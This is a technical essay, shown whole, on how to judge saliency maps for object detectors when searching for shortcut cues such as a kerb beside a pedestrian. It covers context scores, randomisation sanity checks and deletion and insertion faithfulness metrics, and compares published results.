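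| VX-CODE, insertion | DETR, COCO | 95.1% | 52.0% |
| VX-CODE, deletion | DETR, COCO | 96.5% | 64.4% |
| D-RISE | FCOS, COCO | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| ODAM | FCOS, COCO | 91.9% | 73.1% |
| D-RISE | FCOS, CrowdHuman | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ODAM | FCOS, CrowdHuman | 95.5% | 79.5% |

The share outside the box ranges from 36 to 87 per cent across the four rows. All four use the same DETR detections, so these differences come entirely from the methods. Even VX-CODE's two procedures differ by 12 points, because deletion tends to pick the object first. For smaller objects, VX-CODE is also restricted to nearby patches, which raises both shares.

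ODAM's energy share is more than twice as high on FCOS as on DETR. DETR may use more context, but the two papers also selected objects differently. Zhao and Chan used only boxes with an IoU above 0.9 with the true box, while Yamauchi and colleagues accepted 0.8 and also required a class score above 0.7. ODAM also has a better pointing score than D-RISE on FCOS but a worse one on DETR.

Zhao and Chan attribute D-RISE's failure on CrowdHuman to its similarity score, which is weak when there is only one class. The 98.3 per cent share of the map outside the box mostly reflects this failure, though it could be mistaken for extreme reliance on context. The mistake is easy to make because many pedestrian detectors have only one class.

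### When papers reward maps for staying inside the object

Papers that present new methods usually treat a higher pointing score or energy share as better. This assumes that the detector used only the object, but whether it did is what an engineer looking for shortcuts wants to find out. The argument is circular because a study that chooses the map that best stays inside the object will find little reliance on the surroundings.

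Petsiuk and colleagues state this assumption and note that a faithful map of a biased detector should highlight the important context. Yamauchi and colleagues also warn that these scores measure localisation, not faithfulness, and may work less well when a detector uses regions outside the box. Both papers still list good scores among the advantages of their methods.

This comparison can favour the wrong map for the detector that uses mostly the pedestrian. The Shapley values were 0.65 for the pedestrian and 0.15 for the kerb, so a map that matched them would place 81 per cent of its energy on the pedestrian. A method that placed 95 per cent there would score higher because it left out most of the kerb's influence.

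The scores are more useful for comparing detectors, as long as the method, its settings and the objects stay the same. Kang and colleagues compared three classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The average maximum ratio was 0.35 for DINO, which learned its features without labels, and 0.64 for the classifier trained with labels. This suggests training affected how much the models used features outside the box. But a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. The classifier trained with labels had a slightly higher average ratio on images that all three models got right (0.54) than on images that at least one got wrong (0.51).

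### Scoring one internal feature at a time

An energy share for the whole map can hide a cue that matters only through one internal feature. Dreyer and colleagues therefore compute a context score for each channel of the network, using the separate heatmaps that L-CRP makes. For channel i and the detections of one class,

C_i = average over detections of (positive relevance outside the box ÷ all positive relevance)

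where both sums come from the heatmap of channel i. A score near 0 means that the channel responds to the object, and a score near 1 means that it responds to the surroundings. An intermediate score is ambiguous. A channel scores 0.5 if half its relevance lies outside the box in every image, but also if all of it lies outside in half the images and none in the others.

A channel can have a high context score and still matter little. A channel that carries 1 per cent of the total relevance and has a context score of 0.9 contributes 0.9 per cent from outside the box. Another that carries 20 per cent and has a score of 0.4 contributes 8 per cent. An engineer should rank channels by their share of relevance multiplied by their context score, and inspect the highest first.

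Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores by changing the backgrounds of objects. They used random noise, grey-scale noise, plain grey and random colours, each at full strength and half blended with the original. For each channel, they computed a background sensitivity:

S_i = average of |R − R′| ÷ the larger of |R| and |R′|

where R and R′ are the channel's relevance before and after the change. If its relevance falls from 2 to 0.5, for example, the sensitivity is 0.75. A channel with a high context score should also have a high sensitivity.

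For the 50 most relevant channels of a class, the correlation between the two was 0.80 in YOLOv5 and 0.71 in YOLOv6. The typical difference between them, averaged over these detectors and two segmentation networks, was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Dreyer and colleagues computed the context score from raw activations instead, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.71 and 0.66, but the typical difference rose to 0.40. The activation-based scores ranked the channels fairly well but overestimated how much they used the background.

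This is better evidence than a high pointing score, because it tests whether the background matters instead of assuming that it doesn't. However, the context score and the sensitivity both depend on relevance computed with LRP, so an error in how LRP assigns relevance to channels could affect both. The check also measures changes in a channel's relevance, not whether the detector misses the object.

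### Averaging the maps of a class

The scores so far show how much of a map lies outside the object, but not in which direction. Petsiuk and colleagues found the pattern of taps above sinks by averaging maps over a whole class:

1. Make a D-RISE map for every detection of the class.
2. Crop each map to the object and some of its surroundings.
3. Normalise the crops and resize them to the average size for the class.
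4. Average them pixel by pixel.

Averaging saliency maps from different images tends to cancel noise but keeps any cue that always lies in the same place relative to the object. In the average for people, the upper body stood out. The average for giraffes showed whole bodies facing both left and right. Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps for small, medium and large snowboards separately. This is useful because blur of a fixed width takes up more of the crop around a small object.

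Averaging saliency maps weakens cues that change position or matter in only a few images. A kerb just below the feet should survive in an average map of pedestrians, but a traffic light that appears equally often in ten different places would have only a tenth of its strength in each. Grouping similar maps before averaging can help. Petsiuk and colleagues mention earlier work in which this revealed that a classifier relied on a watermark. They found no such anomaly when they tried it on COCO, although the grouping did separate some maps that were mirror images of each other.

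### Seals on ice

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) used scores of this kind to check a Faster R-CNN detector they had trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. They made maps for 76 test images. Their attribution ratio is the share of pixels with middle to high saliency that fall inside the labelled boxes. It resembles an energy share with a threshold, except that every pixel above the threshold counts equally.

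| Method | Attribution ratio | Boxes with the highest point inside |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 68% | 125 of 132 |
| HiResCAM | 59% | 92 of 132 |
| LIME | 49% | 122 of 132 |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM used the same layer and gradients, but HiResCAM adds up the positive and negative contributions of all channels before removing negative totals, while LayerCAM discards negative gradients first. This difference changed the share of hits from 70 to 95 per cent. The attribution ratios varied greatly between images, with standard deviations of 25 to 31 points, so the images with the lowest ratios would be the natural ones to inspect.

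All three methods were biased against highlighting distant ice. Both gradient methods used the last stage of the backbone, where gradients for a two-stage detector lie mostly in and around the cropped box. LIME hides superpixels and fits a simple model to the detector's responses. To make the maps cleaner, Zhou and colleagues modified it to suppress superpixels far from a detection, which also raises the attribution ratio.

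Zhou and colleagues then tested the seals' importance by changing the images. Masking parts of the seal and its immediate edge removed the detection in 97 per cent of cases, noise did so in 80 per cent and blur in 21 per cent. They conclude that the detector relies on the seals' contours rather than on contextual shortcuts. The results support its reliance on contours but don't rule out shortcuts, because a detector that needed both a seal and the surrounding ice would also fail when the seal disappeared. The team had kept only photographs with at least one seal on floating ice, so the test images could hardly show whether the detector would find seals elsewhere.

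The maps were more informative about false detections. In one image, the detector labeled a patch of black ice as a seal with a confidence of 0.58, and all three methods highlighted the ice. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more images of black ice without seals to the training data. A score based on the predicted box would probably have missed this problem, because the misleading feature was inside the box.

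## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

All the measures of a map's spread are useful only if the map reflects the object detector. An edge detector, an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would highlight the pedestrian's outline and the kerb without using the object detector. Its output can look like a saliency map, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that the object detector relies on the kerb as a shortcut.

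In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some popular saliency methods produce maps that closely resemble an edge detector's output. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model learned.

### Removing what the model learned

The first test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and makes the map again for the same image. This removes everything the network learned about pedestrians and kerbs, because that learning is stored in the weights. If the kerb is as bright on the new map as on the old one, its brightness is no evidence that the trained detector uses kerbs. The brightness must come from the image, the network's architecture and the saliency method, which are the same in both runs.

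Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down until the whole network is random. Independent randomisation changes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

The second test trains a new model on the same images with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained such models until they predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95 per cent of the training images, though their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. These models had memorised the training images without learning any real connection between images and labels. If their maps look like those of a properly trained model, the maps can't explain the connection between images and labels. This test requires a full training run, whereas the first requires only new maps.

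### Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Methods that carry the gradient back to the pixels gave the most surprising results. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which removes evidence against the output and produces clean, sharp maps.

Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline image b, often plain black. For each pixel,

score = (x − b) × average gradient over the images on a straight path from b to x

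The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, makes a map for each copy and averages the maps. It can be combined with either of the other methods.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did. For another network, which estimated age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and random weights.

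Analysis of a network with a single convolutional layer shows that the edges in the saliency map come from the architecture. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring ReLU units are active. Uniform areas all share one pattern of active units, while an edge has a different pattern, so edges show up even if the filter is random.

In Adebayo and colleagues' test, integrated gradients maps still showed a bird's outline after several steps of randomisation. The maps also matched the originals closely when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The factor x − b explains the difference. With a black baseline, this factor is large for the white stripes of a crossing and small for dark asphalt, so the stripes stand out even when the gradient is random.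 Their scores are then a mixture of positive and negative values, which a heatmap of absolute values hides. An engineer could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the detector relies on crossings.

### Three object detectors with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on 15 images from COCO. They randomised the weights in stages, starting with the last layers, and made maps for both the class score and the box edges.

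A detector with random weights may report no objects, so there is no detection to explain. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier software toolkit for explaining detectors from the same team, solves this by finding the output units that produce the box in the trained detector and explaining those same units in the untrained one.

To judge the maps from the fully randomised detectors, Padmanabhan and colleagues used six visual criteria:

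| The map from the randomised detector... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| looks like the output of an edge detector | −1 | +1 |
| highlights only the object in question | −1 | +1 |
| highlights more than one object | +1 | −1 |
| has a different texture from the original map | +1 | −1 |
| shows artefacts, such as a checkerboard | −1 | +1 |
| has a different range of values from the original map | +1 | −1 |

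A method that scores on at least one criterion passes and gets an extra point, so the maximum score is 7. Adding SmoothGrad did not change any of the scores.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SSD lost points because its maps looked like the output of an edge detector. Faster R-CNN's maps showed a checkerboard, which usually comes from how filters move across an image. A filter that is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. In the backward pass, the pixels covered twice receive gradients from two filter positions, which creates the checkerboard. The pattern depends on the sizes and steps of the filters, so it remains when the weights are randomized. In *DExT*, the trained Faster R-CNN's maps also showed this pattern.

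Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Three detectors are weak evidence for this, and guided backpropagation doesn't work the same way on all three. EfficientDet has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation removes no negative gradients and works like the plain gradient, which had already passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. EfficientDet's score of 7 therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation is safe to use on a newer detector with ReLUs.

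### How the same maps can pass and fail

The paper draws conflicting conclusions from these results. According to the main text, all the methods pass, because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the measured similarity all changed. But according to the figure captions, Faster R-CNN fails, and according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet passes both the weight and label tests.

The first verdict is possible because the pass mark is low. A method needs only one favourable answer out of six, so it could pass with a total score of −3. A map that kept the same shape and only became fainter would pass, because its range of values had changed. Random weights can easily change the size of the gradients, so this criterion is a poor measure of which regions the map highlights. The second verdict is more useful for an audit, since a checkerboard that appears with or without training can't help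 anyone find a shortcut.

The conclusion about EfficientDet goes beyond the experiments, because Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test only on a version of SSD. They trained it on sonar images of marine debris, then trained a second copy with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates, until its average precision on the training images reached 80 per cent. They report that none of the four methods failed. The maps for a chain differed substantially between the two detectors, but for some other objects only the texture and intensity changed. In one pair of maps, the highest values differed by a factor of more than ten trillion, but this difference disappears when the software scales each map to the full range of colours. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest testing each class separately, which is sensible because the results varied so much.

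The second criterion is also a problem in a search for shortcuts because it assumes that the trained detector ignores context, which is what the search is meant to test. It penalises a randomised detector's map for highlighting only the object, because a trained detector's map should do that if the detector is "not fooled by context or background". Suppose the trained and randomised detectors' maps both highlight the pedestrian and the kerb. The randomised detector's map earns a point for not highlighting only the pedestrian, even though randomisation has not changed what is highlighted. Comparing the two maps directly avoids this assumption.

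### Masking methods and misleading similarity scores

Masking methods have less trouble with edges. D-RISE's masks don't depend on the image, so edges can influence the map only through the detector's output. Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the weights and reported that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible, but they gave no numbers.

Yamauchi and colleagues did measure the change for VX-CODE, on 100 DETR detections. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores and is zero for unrelated maps, was −0.028 for insertion and −0.014 for deletion. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, was 0.144 and 0.312. It compares two maps A and B in small windows and averages the results:

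SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) ÷ (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

The SSIM of 0.312 may be a result of VX-CODE's patches rather than a partial failure. In a window where both maps are uniform, the variances and the covariance are zero, so SSIM's second factor is 1. If one map's value there is 0.9 and the other's is 0.2, the SSIM is still about 0.42. The near-zero rank correlations are better evidence that VX-CODE's maps depend on the trained weights.

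Cosine similarity can mislead even more. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces an image classifier with built-in explanations, reports that RISE maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine close to 1, although the ranking of the patches had changed. RISE's positive offset probably explains this. If a raw D-RISE map scores 0.70 in the pedestrian's box and 0.375 everywhere else, its cosine with a flat map is 0.998. The classifier's built-in maps also had a high cosine after randomisation, 0.963, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches before and after fell to 0.109, about what chance would give.

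### Does the result depend on the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can stay similar after the network is randomised because of the images rather than the saliency method. In a picture of one handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network may respond to it, and a trained network should, so similar maps from the two networks don't show that the method ignores the model.

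They designed tasks in which the maps from a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but highlighted both the espresso and the baboon with the random network.

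Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than measurements over many images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their result also doesn't make guided backpropagation safe, because an engineer can't tell in advance whether a street scene will behave like the espresso or the X-ray. It does show that a scene with several people, kerbs and signs is a more useful test than a close-up of one pedestrian against a plain wall, because the map has many more ways to change.

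### Why a bigger change is not always better

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. Several of them had developed LRP, which does poorly in such rankings, but their arguments don't depend on that. In a test that blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, but the gradient methods scored better in the randomisation test.

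Noise explains part of this contradiction. Two independent noise patterns have a covariance near zero and therefore a very low SSIM, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score. Raw gradients are noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

Cascading randomisation also leaves much of the network intact until its last steps. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about two equally large groups of activations, one at least five times as strong as the other. If the stronger group raises the value of a unit in a random layer above, the chance that the weaker group raises it even more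 is about 6 per cent or less. So a kerb that strongly activates the lower layers will probably stay bright until those layers are random too.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The maps also changed very little, as they should if the model still behaves in much the same way.

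These arguments affect how to read a more recent result. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested maps for a crop-disease classifier on 40 images, using rank correlation.

| Part of the network randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Those and the next group of blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

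The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The first two rows are weak evidence for this conclusion, since most of the network was still trained, so even a faithful map might have changed little. When the whole network was random, SmoothGrad did only slightly worse than Grad-CAM.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model does. They recommend using the test to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. Later papers have moved towards this view. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only alongside other checks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as necessary but not sufficient. This seems right. The objections undermine rankings and partial randomisation, but a map of a crowded street should still change when every weight is randomised.

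### Running the test on a detector

For an audit, a reasonable version of the weight test has five steps:

1. Choose about 100 detections from crowded scenes, with enough of each important class and object size to report them separately.
2. Make each map twice with the trained detector, using new random masks or noise where the method has any. The similarity of these pairs is the highest that the method can be expected to reach.
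3. Randomise every layer, including the normalisation layers, and make the maps again for the same boxes and classes. Repeat this with several sets of random weights.
4. Compare the maps by rank correlation, with and without signs, and by the overlap of their top tenths. Add SSIM if the maps aren't made of uniform blocks.
5. Compute the same scores for pairs of unrelated maps to find the level that chance would give.

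The engineer should judge whether a map passes by randomising all of the detector's weights. Randomising them in stages, from the output layers through the feature pyramid to the backbone, can then help explain a failure. Grad-CAM and ODAM need particular care in staged tests because they multiply gradients by activations. If only the layers above the chosen layer are randomised, its activations don't change, and a kerb may appear bright in the map only because of them. In a two-stage detector, the engineer should also keep the trained detector's proposal, because a randomised first stage would propose different boxes, and that alone would change the map.

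Using more images matters more for variety than for precision. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared maps from trained and fully randomised classifiers on 100 images and found a correlation of 0.278 ± 0.059. If the second figure is the spread between images, 15 images would give an average with a standard error of about 0.015. But 15 images can't cover pedestrians, cyclists and cars at several distances, and the sonar results suggest that a method can do well on one class and poorly on another.

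The second step accounts for noise. If two maps from the same trained detector have a correlation of only 0.3, a fall to 0.2 after randomisation means little, whereas a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 is clear. Looking at the maps also helps, because a randomised detector may give a constant output, which can make its map flat. Rank correlation is undefined for a flat map.

An engineer looking for shortcuts should score the area around the box separately from the area inside it. A map could change completely on the pedestrian while the kerb's edge stayed bright, and a score for the whole image might miss this. With G-CAME, the map can instead stay bright on the pedestrian while the surroundings change, because its Gaussian would probably keep a bright spot in the same place even with random weights.

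The label test is worth adding when the detector is small enough to retrain. If pedestrians are the detector's only class, shuffling the class labels changes nothing, so the engineer has to move the boxes instead.

Passing the test does not prove that a map is accurate. A program that turned the detector's weights into a random pattern would pass easily, but its output would show nothing about kerbs. Combinations that do less well in the test can also produce useful maps. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues removed and restored pixels in the order the maps ranked them, and SSD was the best-explained detector for all four methods, ahead of EfficientDet.

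## Scoring faithfulness and handling methods that disagree

A map that passes the randomisation test depends on what the detector learned, but it may still rank the wrong regions first. To test the ranking, researchers remove or restore parts of the image in the order the map gives and measure how the detection changes. This produces the scores for adding and removing pixels quoted in earlier sections. Most claims that one method is more faithful than another are based on these scores, which often conflict between papers.

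### Deletion and insertion by hand

Deletion starts from the full image and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. After each step, the detector runs again and the tester records how well it still finds the object. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and a low score is good because it means that the first pixels removed were the ones the detection needed. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. Some papers subtract deletion from insertion to get an overall score. (VX-CODE's two searches have the same names, but they choose the order as they go, whereas these tests take it from a finished map.)

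Suppose the street image consists of four patches of equal size: pedestrian, kerb, road and sky. The detector is again the one that relies mostly on the pedestrian (0.8 with both cues visible, 0.6 with the pedestrian alone, 0.1 with the kerb alone). Maps A and B both rank the pedestrian first, but A ranks the kerb second and B ranks it last.

| Share of the image changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
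|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Map A, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Map B, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For map A's deletion curve, this gives 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.05 + 0 + 0) = 0.125. Map A does better on both scores, as it should, because the kerb does affect this detector's output.

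The two scores are less reliable for detectors that combine the cues in other ways.

| What the detector uses | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the pedestrian | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Either is enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If either cue alone can trigger a detection, insertion gives both maps the same score, even though map B misses one of the cues. Deletion gives both maps the same score if both cues are needed, because removing the pedestrian is enough to end the detection.

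A saliency map can get the better deletion score even when it misses part of what the detector uses, as Yamauchi and colleagues found with a planted shortcut. They trained DETR on photographs with a square marker just outside the box of most objects, and the detector came to use both the object and the marker. D-RISE's maps highlighted mainly the marker, while VX-CODE's showed both. For aeroplanes, D-RISE still had the better deletion score, at 0.014 against 0.034 (lower is better). The insertion scores did reflect the missing object, with 0.680 for D-RISE and 0.891 for VX-CODE (higher is better).

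The scores can also favour different methods across a whole benchmark. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared maps for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Hiding regions one at a time gave the best deletion results, but a version of Grad-CAM gave the best insertion results on both datasets. They suggest that insertion tends to favour broader maps and advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

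Both scores use only the order of the values in a map, not their size. If the kerb ranks second, the curves are the same whether its value is 0.64 or 0.01. A good score therefore doesn't validate the energy share, which depends entirely on the values themselves.

When the object is small, each step should remove only a small number of pixels. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses 20 steps, which suits its small images. In the street image, each of 20 equal steps would cover 46,080 pixels, more than eleven times the area of the pedestrian's box. The first step could remove both the pedestrian and the kerb, and the curve would not show which the map had ranked higher. Using much finer steps over the first few per cent of the image avoids this.

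### What to track when the output is a list of boxes

For an image classifier, the height of the curve is the probability of one class. A detector needs a rule for deciding whether the original detection is still there. If the rule checks only the class, a second pedestrian can keep the curve high after the first has disappeared. Andres and colleagues show this in a picture of two people beside a robot arm. Their remedy, D-Deletion, accepts a box only if it has the right class and overlaps the target box by more than a threshold γ. At each step, the height of the curve is

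the highest confidence among boxes with the target class and IoU with the target box > γ

or zero if no such box remains. The threshold matters most for small objects. In one of the settings in *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues require an IoU above 0.9. A shift of 4 pixels gives the pedestrian's box an IoU of 0.82, so this rule would count the pedestrian as lost even though the detector still reports a person in almost the same place. D-RISE's similarity falls gradually instead, but its cosine can miss a drop in confidence.

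The ranking of saliency methods can reverse when the score tracks a different detector output. Padmanabhan and colleagues defined 28 scores, each combining insertion or deletion with one of seven measurements, such as class probability, box overlap or box width, and one of two ways of following a box. They used eight of these scores to rank four gradient methods. On EfficientDet, guided backpropagation came last when deletion tracked class probability and first when it tracked box overlap. The best method overall also differed between the three detectors tested.

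An audit should therefore choose which output the curve tracks based on the hazard. If the concern is that the detector will miss a pedestrian, the curve should track the confidence of the best matching box, which determines whether the box passes the detector's threshold. It should track the box's position if the concern is that the car will misjudge where the pedestrian is.

### Unnatural images and the choice of fill

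Each point on a deletion curve comes from an image with regions removed. If the map follows the pedestrian's outline closely, deletion with a black fill leaves a black silhouette, which the detector may still classify as a person. A faithful map could therefore score poorly, while a map whose deletions break the image into scattered fragments could score well simply because the detector handles such images badly.

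Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a way around this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their test, ROAR, removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model is therefore used to images with missing pixels, but it may also have learned cues that the original model ignored, so the result is weaker evidence about the detector that will be deployed.

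The fill used to replace deleted pixels can determine which method gets the best (lowest) deletion score. The wafer study above tested four classifiers that find defects on semiconductor wafers. It used attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, for ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM for the other three.

| Classifier and method | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
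| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With a zero fill, attention rollout scores best by a wide margin. With a blurred fill, it drops to third and ResNet18 scores best. The paper's explanation is that blurring mixes a small defect with its surroundings without fully removing it, so the classifier can still recognise it. That would penalise a map that locates the defect precisely. Zero is the more natural fill for wafers because it already represents the background, whereas a street photograph has no such neutral value.

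Changing the images had a similar effect. RISE beat all four other pairings on wafers, with deletion scores of 0.09 to 0.13. On photographs of industrial products, it scored between 0.66 and 0.94 and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three classifiers paired with Grad-CAM. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* concludes that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, method and fill, rather than of the heatmap method alone. Its results come from classifiers, but there is no reason to expect detectors to be simpler.

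The fill does not always matter. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared black and blurred fills for VX-CODE, the insertion and deletion curves were nearly identical. But an engineer can't know beforehand whether the fill will matter, so it is worth computing the curves with two fills, at least one of which differs from the fill used to make the map. D-RISE, for instance, hides regions in black, so a deletion test that also uses black may favour it over a gradient method, which doesn't alter the image.

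### Methods that optimise their own score

VX-CODE has a larger advantage because it searches for the order of patches that raises or lowers the similarity fastest, and Yamauchi and colleagues score it by how fast that same similarity rises or falls. It also uses separate orders for the insertion and deletion curves, while most of its competitors have to use a single map for both. On DETR, it scored 0.851 overall, against 0.690 for D-RISE.

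This result shows that a small set of patches can restore the detection, and that D-RISE's ranking does not find that set as quickly. It doesn't show that the detector relies on those patches in the complete photograph, because a search that tries hundreds of patches on a nearly black image may find some that happen to trigger the detector in that setting. An independent check would score the finished order with another fill and a different measure, such as the confidence of the matching box.

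A benchmark can even penalise a method for finding a shortcut. Sakib and colleagues hide the top-ranked pixels outside the object and treat any resulting change in the output as a fault, which they call off-target leakage. They divide it by the change from hiding the top-ranked pixels inside the object:

leakage = |change from hiding pixels outside| ÷ |change from hiding pixels inside|

However, if hiding the kerb changes the output, the network does use the kerb. For the detector that uses mostly the pedestrian, hiding the kerb lowers the similarity by 0.2 and hiding the pedestrian lowers it by 0.7, so the leakage is 0.29. A map that wrongly ranked a patch of sky above the kerb could get a leakage of zero. Someone looking for shortcuts can treat high leakage as a reason to investigate further.

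In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) examined the scores themselves. They found that papers computed the scores inconsistently, which could substantially change the measured faithfulness. They also applied the reliability tests that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. The scores for individual maps could be unreliable and inconsistent, so a ranking of methods based on them could be untrustworthy.

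For an audit, the results on individual maps matter more than the average. A method may have the better mean score over a thousand detections and still score worse on 450 of them, so its mean is a poor reason to trust its map of one pedestrian. Counting the detections on which each method scores higher would show this.

### The same two methods in three papers

Several papers compare ODAM and D-RISE, which makes the pair a useful test of published rankings. In the table's first column, "ODAM" means the paper by Zhao and Chan, "VX-CODE" the one by Yamauchi and colleagues, and "EIVE" the one by Xiang and colleagues. VOC is an older collection of everyday photographs, and ExDark contains photographs taken in poor light. DINO here is a transformer detector, unrelated to the classifier of the same name.

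| Paper introducing | Detector and images | D-RISE, insertion / deletion | ODAM, insertion / deletion | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | FCOS, COCO | 0.434 / 0.734 | 0.503 / 0.727 | ODAM |
| VX-CODE | DETR, COCO | 0.839 / 0.149 | 0.659 / 0.150 | D-RISE |
| VX-CODE | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.867 / 0.152 | 0.854 / 0.148 | Nearly level |
| VX-CODE | Faster R-CNN, VOC | 0.783 / 0.206 | 0.849 / 0.144 | ODAM |
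| EIVE | DETR, COCO | 0.177 / 0.773 | 0.178 / 0.768 | Nearly level |
| EIVE | DETR, ExDark | 0.367 / 0.605 | 0.301 / 0.630 | D-RISE |
| EIVE | DINO, COCO | 0.246 / 0.319 | 0.278 / 0.325 | Split |

ODAM outperforms D-RISE on FCOS. On DETR with COCO, D-RISE outperforms ODAM in one paper, with overall scores of 0.690 and 0.509, but the two tie in another. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, D-RISE scores 0.715 overall and ODAM scores 0.706, but with VOC, D-RISE scores 0.577 and ODAM scores 0.705.

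The gap of 0.009 on Faster R-CNN is probably too small to interpret. In the wafer study, the deletion score's standard deviation across images was about 0.27 for some classifiers. With a similar spread over 1,000 detections, the standard error of a mean would be 0.27 ÷ √1000, or about 0.009.

ODAM and D-RISE have almost the same deletion scores on COCO with both FCOS and DETR, so their ranking depends on insertion. Several differences between the experiments could explain why insertion favours ODAM in one experiment and D-RISE in the other.

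The most likely explanation is that the curves tracked different scores. Zhao and Chan tracked the confidence score, which their ODAM maps also explained. Yamauchi and colleagues tracked the similarity that D-RISE uses to weight its masks. Each experiment therefore favored the method that won it. When Yamauchi and colleagues made and scored maps for box position alone, ODAM took a slight lead on DETR, 0.502 to 0.484. When they did the same for class alone on Faster R-CNN, ODAM led 0.789 to 0.775.

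The detector may matter too. ODAM's maps for FCOS came from the feature pyramid, which DETR lacks. If Yamauchi and colleagues used the last stage of DETR's backbone, as Xiang and colleagues did, the coarser grid would make ODAM's maps of small objects worse.

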